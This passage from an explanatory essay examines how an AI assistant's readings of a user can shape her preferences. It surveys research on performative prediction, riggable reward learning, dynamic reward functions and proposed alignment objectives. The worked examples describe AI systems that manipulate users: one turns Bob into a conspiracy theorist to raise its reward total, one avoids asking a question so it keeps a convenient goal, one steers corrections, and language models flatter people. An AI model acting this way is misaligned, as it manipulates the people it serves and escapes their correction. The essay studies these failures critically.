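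Later work has mostly been about when stable models exist and how good they are. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if people respond gradually enough and the measure of error is well behaved, and that stable and optimal models are close together under these conditions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart otherwise, and identify cases in which a developer can search for the optimal model directly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of algorithms that learn as data arrive also end up stable.

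The early proofs excluded cut-offs, although schools, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a set level. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes this restriction. It proves that however people respond to predictions, a forecaster can always find *calibrated* ones, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, though the forecaster may have to randomise. In the paper's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than predicted if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the prediction is higher. No single prediction is right, but switching at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average.

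These predictions are calibrated but useless, because the event then happens half the time. A forecaster who said 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and have a far smaller error. Perdomo warns that someone who saw only the resulting data could conclude that the predictor had no influence and was "just a great predictor".

Testing a system on some users before releasing it to everyone can add to the illusion that its readings are correct. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the test sample come to fit the predictions while the wider population moves away from them. The paper proves limits on how wrong a model can be in such cases, but these limits loosen as predictions change more people, so a system learns less reliably about people the more it changes them. The paper illustrates this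 with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, in a setting where a prediction of long unemployment can get someone a place on a training course. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) provides methods for putting margins of error on each successive model and on the point the models approach.

### Working back to the unread preference

If the uptake rule is right, a developer can recover Ana's unread preference from how readings change during retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a rule of the same form, in which outcomes combine a *stable signal* that does not depend on the model with feedback from the model's prediction. Its example is a video whose viewing time depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it.

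In Ana's case, the assistant starts with a reading of 0.7 and finds her preference at 0.62. It adopts 0.62 as its new reading, and her preference moves to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.556. Dividing the second correction, 0.064, by the first, 0.08, gives the uptake, 0.8. The part of 0.62 that did not come from the reading is 0.62 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.06, and dividing this by 0.2 gives 0.3, so two rounds are enough to find that value. If the assistant kept retraining instead, its error would shrink by a fifth each time and its reading would approach 0.3.

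This calculation assumes that she keeps returning toward her unread preference. If the first reading instead changes her permanently, 0.62 becomes her new starting point. The assistant updates to 0.62, finds her at 0.62 again, and makes no second correction. The same calculation then gives an uptake of 0 and an unread preference of 0.62, which implies that the assistant never influenced her, even though its influence was permanent. Hardt notes that the method fails if the stable signal or the strength of the feedback changes over time.

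Retraining also fails if uptake is complete (b = 1). Ana then adopts whatever the assistant says, so the first reading never needs correcting and there are no changes to compare. Hardt's proofs assume that the stable signal has some weight, but someone who thinks Ana's preference was open would dispute that. Retraining can recover an unread preference that still exists and still affects her choices, but it can't show that she had one.

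### Learning processes that a system can rig

A system that both learns what someone wants and tries to satisfy it may have a reason to influence the answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that would rule this out. A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the system does can change, on average, which goal it will end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the system's control fix the correct goal and the system only gathers evidence about them. In symbols:

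- P(R | h) = the sum, over every possible environment μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a goal and h is everything the system has done and seen. The history h can change how likely each environment is, but not which goal is correct in a given environment.

Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent says. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who has the banker's goal, and medicine is worth only 1 to a child who has the doctor's. There are three cases:

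- The parents agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favour. Asking either parent reveals it, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career, so the process is influenceable.
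- The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, because the child can pick the answer by picking the parent.

An assistant could do the same with Ana by choosing when to ask her what she wants, if it knew that she asks for free time on Friday evenings and for security on the day the rent is due. Under the uptake rule, an assistant that treats her later preference as the right answer is also riggable, because announcing 0.7 rather than 0.3 moves the answer it will eventually find from 0.30 to 0.62.

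Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a version of the child's problem, played on a small grid. In one run, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent's best policy was never to ask. Until it asked, the banker goal counted for half of its score, so it went for the money and scored 4.9 points by its own measure. Under the "doctor" goal that either parent would have given it, it scored −0.1. An assistant that expects an inconvenient answer from Ana would have a similar incentive not to raise the subject.

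An agent can still have reason to manipulate a process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap its goal to making the other side win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will swap.

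Armstrong and colleagues suggest making a process uninfluenceable by tying the goal to what would have happened without the system. They imagine telling an agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the note would otherwise have contained. Alignment researchers use a similar baseline of inaction in some proposals about what an AI should aim at.

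This fits a realist view of Ana, in which she already had a preference the day before the assistant answered and the assistant could discover it. The definition still applies if nothing had settled her preference, because the correct goal can itself be a matter of probability. An uninfluenceable assistant would then keep giving free time and security equal probability, even after she had thought it over and chosen. A defender of the constitutive view would say that the assistant had ignored her decision. Armstrong and colleagues admit that any process people can correct while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a user who can correct an assistant runs some risk that the assistant will steer her corrections.

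### Withholding and randomising readings

An experiment can distinguish a correct reading from one that made itself true, which later accuracy alone cannot do, by changing the reading while keeping the groups of users similar. One way is for the assistant to make readings of everyone but withhold them for a random group, neither stating them nor acting on them. If the withheld readings are wrong by 0.40 on average and the readings it used are wrong by 0.08, uptake is 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8. Because each person is in only one group, this figure applies to the group and not to Ana individually.

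If the sealed readings are as accurate as the others, that counts against the causal claim for those users and supports the view that the system discovered their preferences. A large gap in accuracy counts against discovery. Researchers could also use the sealed group to test whether a question was open before any reading, by offering the two jobs in different orders and wordings. If people choose security every time, there was nothing for a reading to settle, and the constitutive claim fails for that question. If their choices follow the order of the offers, the question may have been open.

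The other way is to randomise between readings that fit a person's record about equally well. Some people like Ana are told that they value free time, and others that they value security. Suppose readings of 0.7 and 0.3 lead to later preferences of 0.62 and 0.30. The preferences differ by 0.32 and the readings by 0.40, so uptake is again 0.32/0.40, or 0.8. With this method, no group has to go without a reading.

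Chance has to pick the reading. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, explain that ordinary records won't do, because systems base predictions on what people are like. Users whom an assistant reads as valuing free time will differ from the rest even if the reading has no effect. Their method assigns one of two predictions at random, before anyone deploys a model, and compares how often an outcome follows. The minimum number of people in each group is about:

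- N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is the difference between them. If 62% of one group and 30% of the other later chose the job with more free time, about 19 people per group would be enough. For rates of 52% and 50%, the figure is about 4,800. Even these sizes would miss a real effect about half the time, so a careful study would use more. The method also assumes that a reading affects everyone alike. If half the users move toward it and half away from it, the averages could match and the study would find nothing.

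If people end up with the same preference whichever reading they receive, that counts against both the causal and the constitutive claims. If their preferences end up very different, that counts against discovery, because the assistant could have made either reading look right. It doesn't count against realism, since a realist will say that each reading caused a different preference. Partial uptake of the preference among people who accept a reading would count against the simplest constitutive view, as it did in the experiments with swapped faces. No experiment could test the claim that a stored profile determines a preference even if nothing ever uses the profile.

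Large platforms already run experiments of this size. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one in which Netflix divided users into eight groups of about a million and for five weeks showed each group more of one category, such as films, with changes comparable to those in its routine tests. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes an experiment on the film site MovieLens that separated the effect of recommending a film from the effect of displaying it. For each user, films were randomly assigned to be recommended, only displayed, or left alone. Recommending films increased viewing more than displaying them did. Both experiments measured how recommendations affected what people watched. To find out whether tastes had changed, researchers would also need to examine choices made after the recommendations stopped.

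### Waiting, and telling the user

Delaying the measurement can distinguish a misleading record from a real change in preference. Suppose the assistant stops sorting Ana's lists by working hours, and researchers wait three months before offering her a new choice. If she returns to 0.3, the lists had been masking her preference for security, which counts against the claims that the reading had settled her preference or that she had grown into it. If she stays near 0.62, that counts against a misleading record as the explanation. The delay has to be long enough for temporary shifts to fade. In Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment, more than half of the shift in political opinions had disappeared after a week.

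A change that lasts may still be a discovery. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that people often need to try something to find out whether they like it. A viewer who watched documentaries because of a wrong reading may have found a taste that anyone who knew her well could have predicted, while a viewer in the sealed group never had the chance. Researchers can control for this by giving both groups the same films and telling only one group that they love documentaries. Any remaining difference would come from the description. The films should also come one at a time, because the same paper finds that people learn most about their tastes when they try things separately, and that bundles can preserve mistaken beliefs.

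Researchers can also tell users what the system did and then ask them again. They would tell Ana that the assistant had read her as valuing free time, that her record fitted another reading about as well, and that the assistant had put contract terms near the end of every list. They would then show her some jobs in random order. If she drops the reading, she doesn't stand by her earlier judgement now that she knows how it came about. This counts against the joint account, on which she had settled the question by her own judgement. If she keeps the reading and continues to choose short weeks, the record was probably not misleading. A realist and a defender of the constitutive view could both accept that result but would disagree about whether her acceptance made the preference hers or only showed that it already was.

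Disclosure itself influences how people answer. Some people will reject any description a machine gives them, even a correct one, and others will defend it because they have lived by it for a year. So researchers should also disclose readings to people whose readings were correct from the start. If those people reject their readings just as often, Ana's rejection is better evidence of how people react to disclosure than of her preference.

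All four tests require the experimenter to decide what counts as a preference. On Curry's view, what Ana would choose tonight and what she would choose after a rest can both be her preference, relative to different conceptions. An experimenter who picks one after seeing the results could make almost any reading look correct.

### When nobody is unread

Withholding a reading requires people the system has not read, and they may be hard to find. Ana's phone, her employer's software and her film service all make readings of her, and she may not agree to go without them. The research group METR (2026) had a similar problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. It randomly assigned more than 800 tasks from 57 developers to be done with or without AI. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held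 back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay probably also discouraged people. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit. A study that asked people to give up their assistants would similarly lose the users who rely on them most, and perhaps those most influenced by readings.

Randomly assigning users different readings avoids much of this, since everyone keeps the assistant and only the reading differs. It works best on new questions. When Ana's two job offers arrive, other systems may already have shaped her tastes, but none has told her which offer she prefers.

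Another option is to estimate the influence from existing records, and *Deconvolving Feedback Loops* (2017) proposes a way to do this from people's ratings alone. Any such method has to assume something about how recommendations affect people because, as with Sam's urn, viewers who take whatever they are offered can produce the same clicks as viewers with real tastes.

Influence can also spread between the groups. If Ana receives one reading and her sister the other, they will probably talk, and each may move toward what the other was told. The experiment would then underestimate how much people adopt the readings they are given. Researchers could assign the same reading to whole families or offices, but they would need many more participants.

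A deeper version of the objection is that nobody was ever neutral. Ana's parents, teachers and sister told her what she liked long before she had an assistant, and even a list in random order has something at the top. Mindshaping theorists would add that a person whom nobody had ever interpreted might not have preferences of this kind. But the tests don't need a neutral person, because they estimate the difference one reading makes to someone whom other people have already shaped, and that difference is the part the system is responsible for.

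If someone has talked to assistants since childhood, researchers could still estimate the effect of today's reading by randomising it. But they could not estimate what she would have preferred if no system had ever read her. If everyone her age grew up the same way, there would be nobody to compare her with.

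## What an AI should aim at when its readings change the user

A developer who knew exactly how much a reading had changed someone would still have to decide what the assistant should aim at. "Satisfy the user's preferences" could refer to the preferences the user has now or to those she would have had without the reading. Suppose Ana now chooses free time over security 62% of the time, but would do so 30% of the time if the assistant had never read her. The two preferences would often favour different jobs. An uninfluenceable learning process would aim at the 30% preference, but that doesn't explain why Ana should have to live by a preference she no longer has.

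*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must now disobey either her earlier instruction or her current one. The case gets harder if the assistant helped to change her mind. Suppose its developer trained it to maximise her satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

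### Bob and the conspiracy content

Researchers usually model an AI system's decisions with a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function whose total the system tries to maximise. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their *dynamic-reward* model has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, s
- the person's possible *cognitive states*, θ, which include anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
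- the system's possible actions, a
- a rule that gives the probability of each next s and next θ, given the current ones and the system's action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores every possible step.

Two cognitive states can give the same action different scores, and nothing in the model determines which score should count.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. At first Bob scores the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to his original state.

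Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment. Over two steps, showing him conspiracies earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person would give higher scores on average after the change than the system could ever earn without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

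Even if −100 is too small a number for something Bob would hate so much, a score of −1,000 would only delay the problem, since influencing him would still give the higher total over thirteen steps or more. Bob could make his score more negative whenever the system planned further ahead, but the later Bob could raise his own scores in response, and this could go on indefinitely. The totals also make sense only if we can compare the two Bobs' scores on a single scale, which many philosophers and economists doubt.

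### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give a system whose users change.

| Objective | Whose evaluations count | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Converts him, given three steps or more | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
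| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those Bob would have had at each moment without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, provided his preferences develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence, such as teaching |
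| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Requires someone to know which preferences are correct |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state Bob could reach | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

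Two of these objectives resemble common practice. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time is close to optimising real-time reward. Training a language model on people's judgements of its answers is close to optimising final reward, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models flatter people.

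A system that optimizes initial reward can still change the user's preferences, although this objective looks safer because the system judges outcomes by the original preferences and so gains nothing directly from changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant can give him the push he needs, but once he is a poet he will hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. The same is true under natural-shifts reward, because without the assistant he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

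Making a system plan only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing users either. Such a system will choose clickbait because it raises a reader's satisfaction now, even though it lowers her trust in the site later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait for that reason.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes its first test, *unambiguous desirability*, if in every cognitive state the person could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it could not improve by the standards of one state without making it worse by those of another. This allows influence that all of the person's possible selves would welcome. In Bob's case no influence passes, because he objects to conspiracy content before his conversion and to its absence afterwards.

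Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful. Their evidence is a few small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would with real people. Another example better explains why they doubt a cleverer formula would help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges now, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she is tired. The numbers in her example are the same as in Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, yet any formula that takes only these numbers as input must treat the two alike.

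The difference must lie in something the numbers don't include, perhaps whether Diana chose to have a trainer or how each kind of influence works. Carroll and colleagues name as a limitation that the model cannot directly represent a wish about being influenced, such as Diana's wish that someone would make her exercise.

### What counts as doing nothing

Three of the eight objectives compare the system with inaction, and so does the model's definition of influence. Under that definition, a system influences someone's preferences if it changes the probabilities of the ways those preferences could develop, compared with a policy of always doing nothing.

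In practice it is often unclear what doing nothing would be, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. When Ana asks about the two jobs, doing nothing could mean that the assistant refuses to answer, lists the facts about each job in random order, or doesn't exist. If it didn't exist, she might ask her sister, who would press her to take the hospital job. Compared with that baseline, even a neutral list of facts counts as influence, because it leaves Ana less inclined towards the hospital than her sister would have.

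The definition also gives an odd result when a person's preference is unsettled. Suppose that without the assistant, Ana would be equally likely to come to favour free time or security, depending on minor circumstances. If the assistant tossed a coin to choose between them and talked her into whichever one it picked, those probabilities would stay the same. By this definition, the assistant wouldn't have influenced her, even though it decided which preference she ended up with.

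### When there is no definite preference to satisfy

The model assumes that Bob has one definite reward function at every moment, even though it changes. Carroll and colleagues define this as whatever the best available reward-learning method would output if applied to him at that moment. They choose this definition because they doubt that anyone could discover a person's "true" reward function, or that a single one exists for their whole life. In effect, a person's preference in the model is what an interpreter would attribute to them, and the interpreter is real software rather than an ideal one.

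For Bob this makes little difference, because any sensible method would find that he dislikes conspiracy content. Ana's record fits two readings equally well, so one good method might output "free time" and another "security". If her assistant uses the first method and then aims at her initial reward, it will protect a preference that its own method supplied. A developer would think the assistant was serving Ana as she was before it influenced her.

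Indeterminacy therefore adds a problem to those that Carroll and colleagues describe. They ask which of a person's successive preferences should count, but Ana may not have had an initial preference. Making the assistant uncertain between the two readings doesn't solve this. Assigning each a probability of 50% is appropriate only if one of them is true and the assistant doesn't know which, and in Ana's case it's possible that neither is true.

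### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. People build their preferences out of values and reasons, in particular circumstances and under the influence of others, so an assistant that treats those preferences as basic will misunderstand them. They propose that AI systems instead meet the standards appropriate to their roles, as we expect professionals to, so a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

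They also consider a less radical answer, which is to aim at what a person would want if she were better informed. This would help Ana if she hadn't noticed that she began refusing overtime when she started sleeping badly. But it can't settle what to do if a year of short weeks changes what she values, since her new preference may be just as well informed as her old one.

A good assistant, as they describe it, doesn't assume that it knows what a person prefers, and doesn't carry her preferences over from one part of her life to another without good reason. When a choice is hard because neither option is better, it recognises this, helps her make an informed choice and stays neutral between them. This standard fits Ana's case well. The assistant broke it by telling her that free time clearly mattered most to her, whether it had discovered her preference, caused it or merely produced a misleading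 record.

The proposal is also fairly practical. When developers hire people to compare a model's answers, they usually ask which is more helpful or less harmful, not which one the rater personally prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this training already teaches models a standard for their role, although developers describe it as learning human preferences. A developer could ask the same raters to mark down answers that make claims about what users want based on little evidence.

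However, this description of a good assistant depends on telling acceptable influence from manipulation, which is the hardest part of the problem. The assistant should let a person's values change through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection and even drift, but avoid manipulating her. Bob and Diana differ precisely in whether the influence is acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that the boundary is not obvious and leave the details for society to decide. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that if communities have to work out such standards together, the results will depend on how well each community can deliberate, which could worsen existing inequalities.

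Role standards are therefore most useful where nearly everyone agrees. Few people would defend an assistant that hid Ana's contract terms at the end of a list because it had profiled her as not caring about them. The standards give less guidance about an honest assistant whose suggestions gradually change her.

### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape people and propose limits on how they do it. They think ParetoUD makes alignment trivial, because a system can always pass by doing nothing. In their model, a person has several layers of preference at once, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. A system should try to improve the person's well-being while respecting five constraints:

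- *Inner coherence* limits how much conflict it may cause between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, looking back, doesn't regret how things went.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast it may shift her preferences, compared with a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids it to worsen factual errors that affect what she wants.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells it to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

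These constraints would allow some of the influence that a baseline of inaction rules out. For example, the assistant could correct Ana's belief that the hospital never agrees to shorter hours, even if that changed which job she wanted. Kanwal and Tran also let the baseline vary. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's instead of with no teaching.

Bounded influence is the constraint that bears most directly on readings. At each step, the system compares the person's average preference under its policy with her average preference under the baseline. Each distance must stay below one limit, and the sum of the distances must stay below another. Suppose the limit per step is 0.1, Ana's unread preference for free time is 0.3 and her uptake is 0.8. Stating a reading r moves her preference by 0.8 × (r − 0.3), so the assistant may state a reading no higher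 than 0.425. To calculate this maximum, it would have to know her unread preference, which is what it was trying to discover.

Comparing averages also misses some large changes. If Ana's preference would have stayed at 0.5 without the assistant, and the assistant moves it to either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, her average preference is still 0.5 and the assistant's measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this change because it compares all the probabilities.

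Other constraints could reward the changes they are meant to prevent. Ana is torn between free time and security, and the quickest way to make her preferences more coherent might be to talk her out of caring about security. Reflective endorsement, like final reward, uses her preferences at the end to evaluate the outcome, so she will approve if the assistant has changed her enough. Kanwal and Tran rely on the constraints to check one another, and bounded influence would forbid some of these changes, but how many depends on the baseline and the limits, which they leave to designers. They acknowledge that their list reflects moral choices and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

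### Being true to oneself

Brown evaluates recommenders by whether they help people be authentic. One part of authenticity, which Brown takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is acting on desires you want to have. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents may want to go to work each morning and still wish she wanted something else. Another part is understanding yourself well enough to know which desires you endorse, or to form ones that suit you.

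This gives a system a target other than people's behavior. A user might watch a video for twelve seconds because she loves such videos, hates them, or was interrupted by her husband. Even when she chose to watch, she may wish she hadn't. Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their screen time. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78% set binding ones and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. A recommender that learned only from their earlier screen time would have inferred that they wanted more.

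But a reading can also change which desires someone endorses. After a year with the assistant, Ana may be proud of putting her time first, and when Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he thoroughly approves of his interests. Brown's emphasis on self-understanding helps because it requires systems to explain themselves. If Ana knew that the assistant had sorted her options by working hours, she could take that into account when she asked herself what she wanted. Brown adds that an explanation such as "users like you enjoyed this" is worthless unless the system defines "like you", since the phrase might refer to Ana's habits or only to her neighbourhood.

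Giving people more control can also work against self-understanding. If Netflix and Spotify had suggested only what Ellie House asked for, she might never have wondered whether she was bisexual. Brown therefore recommends that systems mention the pattern in a user's choices and leave the conclusion to her, for instance by saying that she often chooses things popular with a certain group and asking whether she would like more. This is still a reading, but it describes what she has done rather than who she is.

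### Keeping several readings open

An assistant that can't choose between two readings can look for actions that are good on both. Suppose that on the free-time reading the studio job is worth 10 to Ana and the hospital job 2, and that on the security reading the values are reversed. Without advice, she is equally likely to take either job, so the average value is 6 on either reading. Recommending the studio would raise this to 10 on one reading and lower it to 2 on the other. Now suppose the assistant suggests asking the hospital for a permanent post with a four-day week, which would be worth 8 on both readings. On both readings, this suggestion is better than no advice.

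Carroll and colleagues apply their test of unambiguous desirability to the different people a user might become, and the calculation here applies it to rival readings of Ana at a single time. It needs no probabilities, so it works even if neither reading is true. But somebody still has to decide which readings to include. If the assistant had to satisfy every reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows, it could hardly ever help, because nearly every suggestion scores below doing nothing on at least one of them. It has to limit itself to readings that make reasonable sense of Ana, as charity requires.

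Sometimes no option is good on every reading. The hospital may refuse a four-day week, and both employers may want an answer by Friday. The assistant could ask Ana, but a question can shape her preference too. If it asks, "Do you care more about your time or your security?", she may see the choice in those terms and forget that she likes the people at the studio. Kanwal and Tran describe asking as an intervention in its own right. They cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor gives the odds of survival rather than the equivalent odds of death. Some users also don't want to answer questions. Brown notes that many people see little point in the controls that platforms already offer, although they might use better ones more.

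A more open question would probably steer her less. The assistant could ask what a good week would look like in two years, or which job she would regret losing more. DiscoverLLM's method of showing people options could also help, as long as the options differ enough for her to reject the assistant's first guess.

### What developers tell their assistants

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to behave, says that being helpful means more than naively following instructions or pleasing the user. It says that help should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and that Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

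These two aims can conflict. To care about Ana's deep interests, an assistant has to form some idea of what they are, but treating her as someone who can determine what is good for her means leaving that decision to her. The assistant can do both if it uses its reading of her to decide what to mention, such as her poor sleep or the length of the contract, and doesn't present that reading as a fact about her. The document generally relies on good judgement rather than strict rules, so much depends on how well Claude can tell these two uses of a reading apart in a conversation.

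OpenAI relies more on instructions. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says its models should follow a chain of command that covers the company's rules and the instructions of developers and users. The company doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, partly, it says, out of respect for human autonomy. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) says models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and should work to understand a user's goals, clarify assumptions and help her make her own best decisions.

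An assistant that follows its user's instructions avoids some bad readings, but it can still change what the user wants. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version ranks explicit instructions above implicit ones from the same source, and then later instructions above earlier ones. If Ana says that the pension matters to her, this should override anything the assistant has inferred from her messages. But when Alice asks for fast food after telling her assistant to refuse such requests, both instructions are explicit, so the later one takes priority. That is usually sensible, since people should be able to change their minds. But an assistant that had worn down Alice's resolve would also be following the rules when it ordered the food.

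Some people value respect for autonomy more than others do. An article in Lawfare describes Anthropic's document as distinctively Western and liberal, because the document treats the self-determining individual as the main object of moral concern. Someone who makes large decisions with her family might not want an assistant that keeps handing the question back to her alone. The assistant could ask who else has a say, which would respect her way of deciding without assuming that she decides the way everyone else does.

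### Refusing to interpret

An assistant can't easily avoid attributing some preferences to its users, even if a cautious developer tells it never to do so. If Ana asks for a summary of the two jobs, the assistant has to put something first, and putting salary first suggests that salary is what people in her position care about. Kanwal and Tran argue that a system that structures how people interact with it is never neutral, because it makes some actions easier than others.

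Silence also leaves other influences in place. Ana's sister, her old boss and the hospital's recruiter all have views about what she wants. If an assistant notices a link between her poor sleep and her refusals of overtime but doesn't mention it, she is more likely to accept someone else's account of her. The loss is probably greatest for people with nobody else to ask.

A system can change what someone wants without attributing any preference to them. In one of Brown's examples, a colleague asks the unhappy lawyer whether she always saw herself practising law. The colleague says nothing about her preferences, but the question leads her to realise, or perhaps decide, that she wants to be a painter. An assistant that avoided every such question would make her less likely to consider becoming a painter.

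So a ban on readings would replace one kind of influence with others that are harder to notice. Ana can dispute a sentence about herself, but she can't easily dispute the order of a list if she doesn't know the assistant chose it. The case for silence is stronger when the assistant has little evidence or nobody has asked for its opinion, and strongest for unprompted remarks that the assistant would repeat in every conversation.

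### What Ana's assistant should say

The philosophical views differ on what Ana's assistant should do, but less than they differ on what preferences are. If preferences depend on what an ideal interpreter would conclude, the assistant should say when competing readings fit equally well, because a definite answer would be false or at least unjustified.

Under Curry's version of interpretivism, the assistant should also say what it means by a preference. It might find that she would take the studio job if she chose tonight, but the hospital job if she chose after two months' rest. Telling her both is more informative than calling one of them what she really wants.

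A realist who thinks Ana already has a preference will want the assistant to find it without changing it. This favours asking Ana what she wants before offering a reading. Her answer is then evidence that the assistant's reading hasn't influenced, and comparing it with what she says later can show whether her view changed. A realist could also recommend that the assistant offer no reading until it has good evidence, since a premature guess may change the preference it is trying to find.

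Defenders of the constitutive view have the most reason to want an assistant to offer its readings as suggestions. On the joint account, Ana settles an open preference by considering a description and accepting it, so she needs to know she is free to reject it. The assistant should give her both readings, with the evidence for each, and stop sorting her options by either while she decides. Moran's account of making up one's mind supports a similar approach, since it would have the assistant direct her attention to the jobs and not to her profile.

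Mindshaping theorists think that what happens after an interpretation is offered matters as much as its wording. People will always influence one another by describing what the other wants, and the safeguard is that they can argue about those descriptions. An assistant could imitate some of this by dating its notes about her, showing them to her when it relies on them, and asking after a few months whether they still fit. If she took the studio job and now worries about money, the assistant should tell her about the pension in the next job it finds for her, even if she doesn't ask.

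An assistant that expresses doubt should still do less damage when it is wrong, as the tentative predictions in Adomavicius and colleagues' experiment did. But it will also help less when it is right, which matters for someone who has misread herself for years and needs a friend to say so plainly. Expressing doubt seems better in Ana's case, because the evidence is evenly balanced and the choice is hard to reverse.

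She may still find this exasperating and ask the assistant to tell her what to do. It can answer without claiming to know what she wants. For example, it might recommend the hospital job because she could ask for shorter hours later, while the studio can promise her only a year. She can reject that argument by disagreeing about the jobs, without first deciding what kind of person she is.
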